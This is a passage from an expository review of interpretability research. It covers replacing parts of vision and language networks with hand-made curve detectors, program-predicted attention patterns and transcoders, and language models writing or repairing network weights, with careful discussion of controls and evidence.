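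Finally, an explanation should predict what happens when the researcher changes the inputs or weights, and its predictions should differ from those of its rivals. Stander and colleagues made several correct predictions, but Wu and colleagues' control network behaved in much the same way, so it helps to work out what each rival predicts before running the experiment. The disagreement about clocks could be tested by fixing the attention of a trained clock network so that it always passes on *a* and *b* in equal shares. Accuracy should collapse if attention does the multiplying, as in the original clock explanation, but most answers should stay the same if the neurons receive little more than the sum of two circular embeddings.

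## Replacing parts of vision and language networks

Researchers have no equivalent of the sum of cosines for image and language networks, so they have to start from looser descriptions. They have used such descriptions to build working replacements for a family of neurons in an image network and for the attention patterns of several language models.

### Hand-made curve detectors

Some early neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 respond to curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied how InceptionV1's weights build these neurons from line and edge detectors, then used the same ideas to make a small network from scratch. The hand-made version has hundreds of neurons over five layers, according to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, and a short Python program filled in its weights.

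Cammarata and colleagues compared the hand-made curve neurons with the natural ones on synthetic curves. Their activations approximately matched over a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence for the explanation, because an error in any of the five layers could have made the activations differ, and there was no training to correct it.

By Palumbo and colleagues' definitions, however, comparing activations tests equivalence rather than replaceability. Photographs also contain fur, shadows and clutter, and the later layers of InceptionV1 may rely on how curve neurons respond to those. A match on clean synthetic curves therefore doesn't show whether InceptionV1 would classify photographs equally well with the hand-made neurons in place of its own.

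Replacing only the known curve neurons in InceptionV1 might leave some of its curve detection to the trained weights. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons and that filled gaps in the known set.

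### Programs that predict attention

For each token (a word or part of a word), an attention head calculates how much attention to give to that token and each earlier one. These amounts form the attention pattern, a table with one row per token, where each row adds up to 1. The head then copies information from the tokens it attends to.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced attention patterns with the output of Python programs that take only the text as input. They first ran four language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and recorded the patterns of every attention head. For each head, they wrote a prompt summarizing the strongest 2.5% of the attention weights and asked Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, for a program that would predict the head's pattern on new sentences. The programs could call standard tools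 for analyzing grammar.

Hayes and colleagues then showed Claude the sentences on which its program had done best and worst, and Claude revised the program once. They kept whichever version scored better on sentences they had held back. The resulting 1,664 programs, one for each head, cost about $150 in total.

The score is the overlap between the real pattern A and the predicted pattern Â:

overlap = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ).

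If a word gives 80% of its attention to the first word of the text and 20% to itself, and the program predicts 100% for the first word, the smaller values at each position add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2. The overlap is the ratio of these sums, 67%. In general, a program that puts a share m of the attention in the right place scores m/(2 − m), so an overlap of 70% means that about 82% of the attention is in the right place.

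In the last step of the selection, Hayes and colleagues tried every program written for a model on every head of that model and kept the best program for each head. That program had nearly always been written for another head (95.8% of the time in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama). In TinyLlama, this step raised the average overlap from 28% to 67%. Most of the original programs therefore described the heads they were written for poorly, and much of the success comes from programs general enough to fit many heads.

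Many of these general programs send most of the attention to the first word. Heads with this pattern are often "attention sinks", which attend mostly to the first word when they have little useful information to add. Their attention patterns are easy to predict, but the network may not need these heads.

### Replacing the heads

To test the programs, Hayes and colleagues inserted the predicted patterns into three of the running models, GPT-2, TinyLlama and a Llama model with 3 billion weights. They started with the heads whose programs fitted best and worked down the list. (The fourth model, BERT, reads text in both directions, and the programs fitted it much less well.)

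They first measured perplexity on TinyStories. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word as if choosing among 10 equally likely words. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, which is modest for such a large change but not negligible. For comparison, Kim, in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, reports an 11% reduction in perplexity in a different model and equates it to making the network about 1.5 times larger.

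In the first control, Hayes and colleagues sorted the programs into six categories, such as first-word programs and grammatical ones, and gave each head a random program from a category other than its own. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced. The categories overlapped, so some of the "wrong" programs may have been nearly right, which makes the damage more striking. But this control is easy to beat, because a wrong pattern copies irrelevant information into the network. Deleting the same heads did much less harm.

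Deletion is the more demanding control. The table compares it with the programs.

| Model | Heads | Average overlap | Perplexity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 69% | programs better at every level tested | nearly the same until about half the heads |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 74% | the same until about a quarter of the heads, then programs better | nearly the same until about a third of the heads |
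| Llama 3B | 672 | 79% | programs better at every level tested | programs better |

(The appendix gives lower average overlaps for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61% and 67%.)

The question-answering results come from six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Hayes and colleagues could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant loss of accuracy. Their conclusion that the programs "almost completely capture" what those heads do is too strong for GPT-2 and TinyLlama. Deleting the heads did about as little harm over most or all of that range, so these tests could hardly distinguish a good program from a bad one. A small loss could also go unnoticed because each test has only 200 questions, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

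The perplexity results for GPT-2 and the 3B Llama model are better evidence, because in both models the programs did better from the start than deletion did. A useful further test would be to give every head the same first-word program and measure how much of that advantage remains.

Even a program that matches a head's attention perfectly would explain only where the head attends, because the trained weights still determine what it copies. For example, a program that always attends to the previous word could match a head's attention exactly without showing whether the head passes on the word's meaning, spelling or grammatical role.

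The programs also compute attention patterns directly from the text, whereas a trained head compares activations from earlier layers. The polynomials of Nanda and colleagues similarly worked directly from a and b. Errors in early heads therefore cannot disturb the patterns of later heads that also run on programs, which makes the test less demanding than running hand-built steps in sequence.

### Learned stand-ins

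Researchers more often replace parts of language models with components trained for the purpose. A transcoder, for example, is a separate network that learns to produce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It usually has far more neurons than the layer, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given word. The few active ones are often easier to interpret than the layer's neurons.

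Replacing the layer with a transcoder tests how well the transcoder imitates the layer. It is a weak test of any human explanation, because people explain the transcoder only after it has been trained. They look at what activates each neuron and give it a label such as "names of months", and the transcoder would work just as well if those labels were wrong.

Imitating an MLP layer with a transcoder also increases the number of fitted constants. Each MLP layer of the smallest GPT-2 has about 4.7 million weights, and a transcoder with 24,576 neurons would need about 38 million. Swaroop's recipe, by contrast, greatly reduced the number of fitted constants.

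Researchers could still use a transcoder to test labels by replacement. For the "names of months" neuron, they could write a program that sets the neuron's value from the text alone, substitute it for the neuron's own computation, and see whether the model's predictions change. The transcoder would connect the program's output to the rest of the network.

### Language models that write weights

Until recently, people made networks by hand by choosing the weights themselves or writing a compiler such as Tracr. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) instead asked a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to identify what trained networks do, repair faulty networks and write new ones without training. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on other networks, and added controls and multiple attempts.

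Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that the language model Astra read raw weights as text, without tools, in only three experiments, all on small networks. For the larger networks, it wrote Python code to analyze or change them.

One of Kundu's repairs involved MountainCar, a simulation in which a car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to swing back and forth to build up speed. Kundu trained a network that always pushed the car right, so the car never reached the top, then gave Claude the network's weights, the simulator's code and one recorded attempt. In five separate tries, without being able to test anything, Claude wrote edits that raised the success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%.

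The edits overrode what the network had learned instead of correcting it. Each one turned a hidden neuron into tanh(1000v), where v is the car's velocity. At a velocity of just 0.01, this is tanh(10), which is almost exactly 1, and at −0.01 it is almost exactly −1. The neuron's output therefore indicates only the direction of motion, and the new output weights make the car push in that direction, which is a well-known solution to MountainCar. Four of the five edits switched off the rest of the network, and the fifth outweighed it.

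Claude's repairs of a network for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, were similar. The original network hovered and never landed. In all five edits, Claude rebuilt from memory a landing program that comes with the game software. The best edit landed between the flags in 85.6% of attempts, slightly more often than the landing program (80.3%).

Kundu also had Claude write whole networks from zero, and found a known controller in every one:

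- For CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, the network adds up the position, angle and two speeds with fixed weights and pushes left or right depending on the sign. It uses six of its 4,610 weights and gets a perfect score.
- For Breakout, it moves the paddle towards the ball. Claude remembered from published notes which bytes of the game's memory hold the two positions.
- For Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that has to swing upwards, it uses a version of a published swing-up rule. This did worse than a briefly trained network.

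The MountainCar and LunarLander networks used much the same controllers as the repairs. When Claude could watch its networks play and revise them, it moved away from the recalled solutions. In LunarLander, its network at first chose the same action as the standard program in about 90% of situations. After 22 rounds of feedback, that share had fallen to 67%, and the network's score had risen above the scores of both the standard program and a fully trained network.

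Takehi and colleagues report similar successes with Astra. The network Astra wrote for a simplified Breakout scored 517 points, compared with 25 for a network trained for 500 million steps. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that Astra first designed a program that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then turned that program into weights. Maier calls this a genuine ability but not evidence that Astra understands weights produced by training.

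The same is true of an experiment with handwritten digits. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 write all 5,994 weights of an image classifier. The only feedback Claude received was the classifier's score and a table of its mistakes. Three runs reached 88% to 91% accuracy on unseen digits. The networks used hand-drawn digit templates and line detectors, and some also detected loops and corners, as computer vision systems did before deep learning. Kim's program goes further and fills over 97% of a language model's stored weights with statistics from a large collection of text, but the rest still need training.

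### Why a working network is not an explanation

As with Gromov's formula for addition, the success of these hand-written networks doesn't show that trained networks use the same algorithms. A network trained to play Breakout might predict where the ball will land, follow it from moment to moment, or use a method no one has thought of. Cammarata and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their hand-made neurons with particular neurons in InceptionV1.

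Repairs pose a further difficulty because they are meant to change what the network does. The MountainCar edits succeeded because they changed the network's behavior. An edit that overrides the trained neurons would work equally well no matter what those neurons had been computing.

Repairs that leave most of the network running can reveal more, but they still may not identify a cause. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, often repeats itself until it runs out of space when solving mathematics problems. Astra traced this to one direction in the activations, which two middle layers write to, and removed that direction by changing 0.016% of the weights. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. This ablation is evidence that the looping depends at least partly on that direction.

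In Kundu's replication, Claude raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% without changing the middle layers. Its most successful edit scaled down all the logits, made the word "Wait" less likely and made the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely. The scaling has nearly the same effect as choosing words more randomly, and it alone accounted for about a third of the gain. Since two such different edits stop most of the loops, the success of either one is weak evidence about why the model loops.

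The experiments produced some claims about trained networks that others can check. Kundu gave Claude the middle layers of three small language models and asked which heads copy repeated text. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that Kundu had found by running the complete models, although it often named extra heads. A replacement test could go further by using a program in the style of Hayes and colleagues. At each character, the program would find the previous occurrence of the same character and attend to the character that followed it. If the explanation is right, the model should continue repeated text as well as before, and deleting the head should make the model worse at this.

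Claude's diagnosis of the LunarLander network would be just as easy to test. Claude concluded that the network keeps the vertical speed at zero and barely responds to altitude, and Kundu's measurements were consistent with this. A controller built from that description should hover in the same places as the original and fail to land for the same reason.
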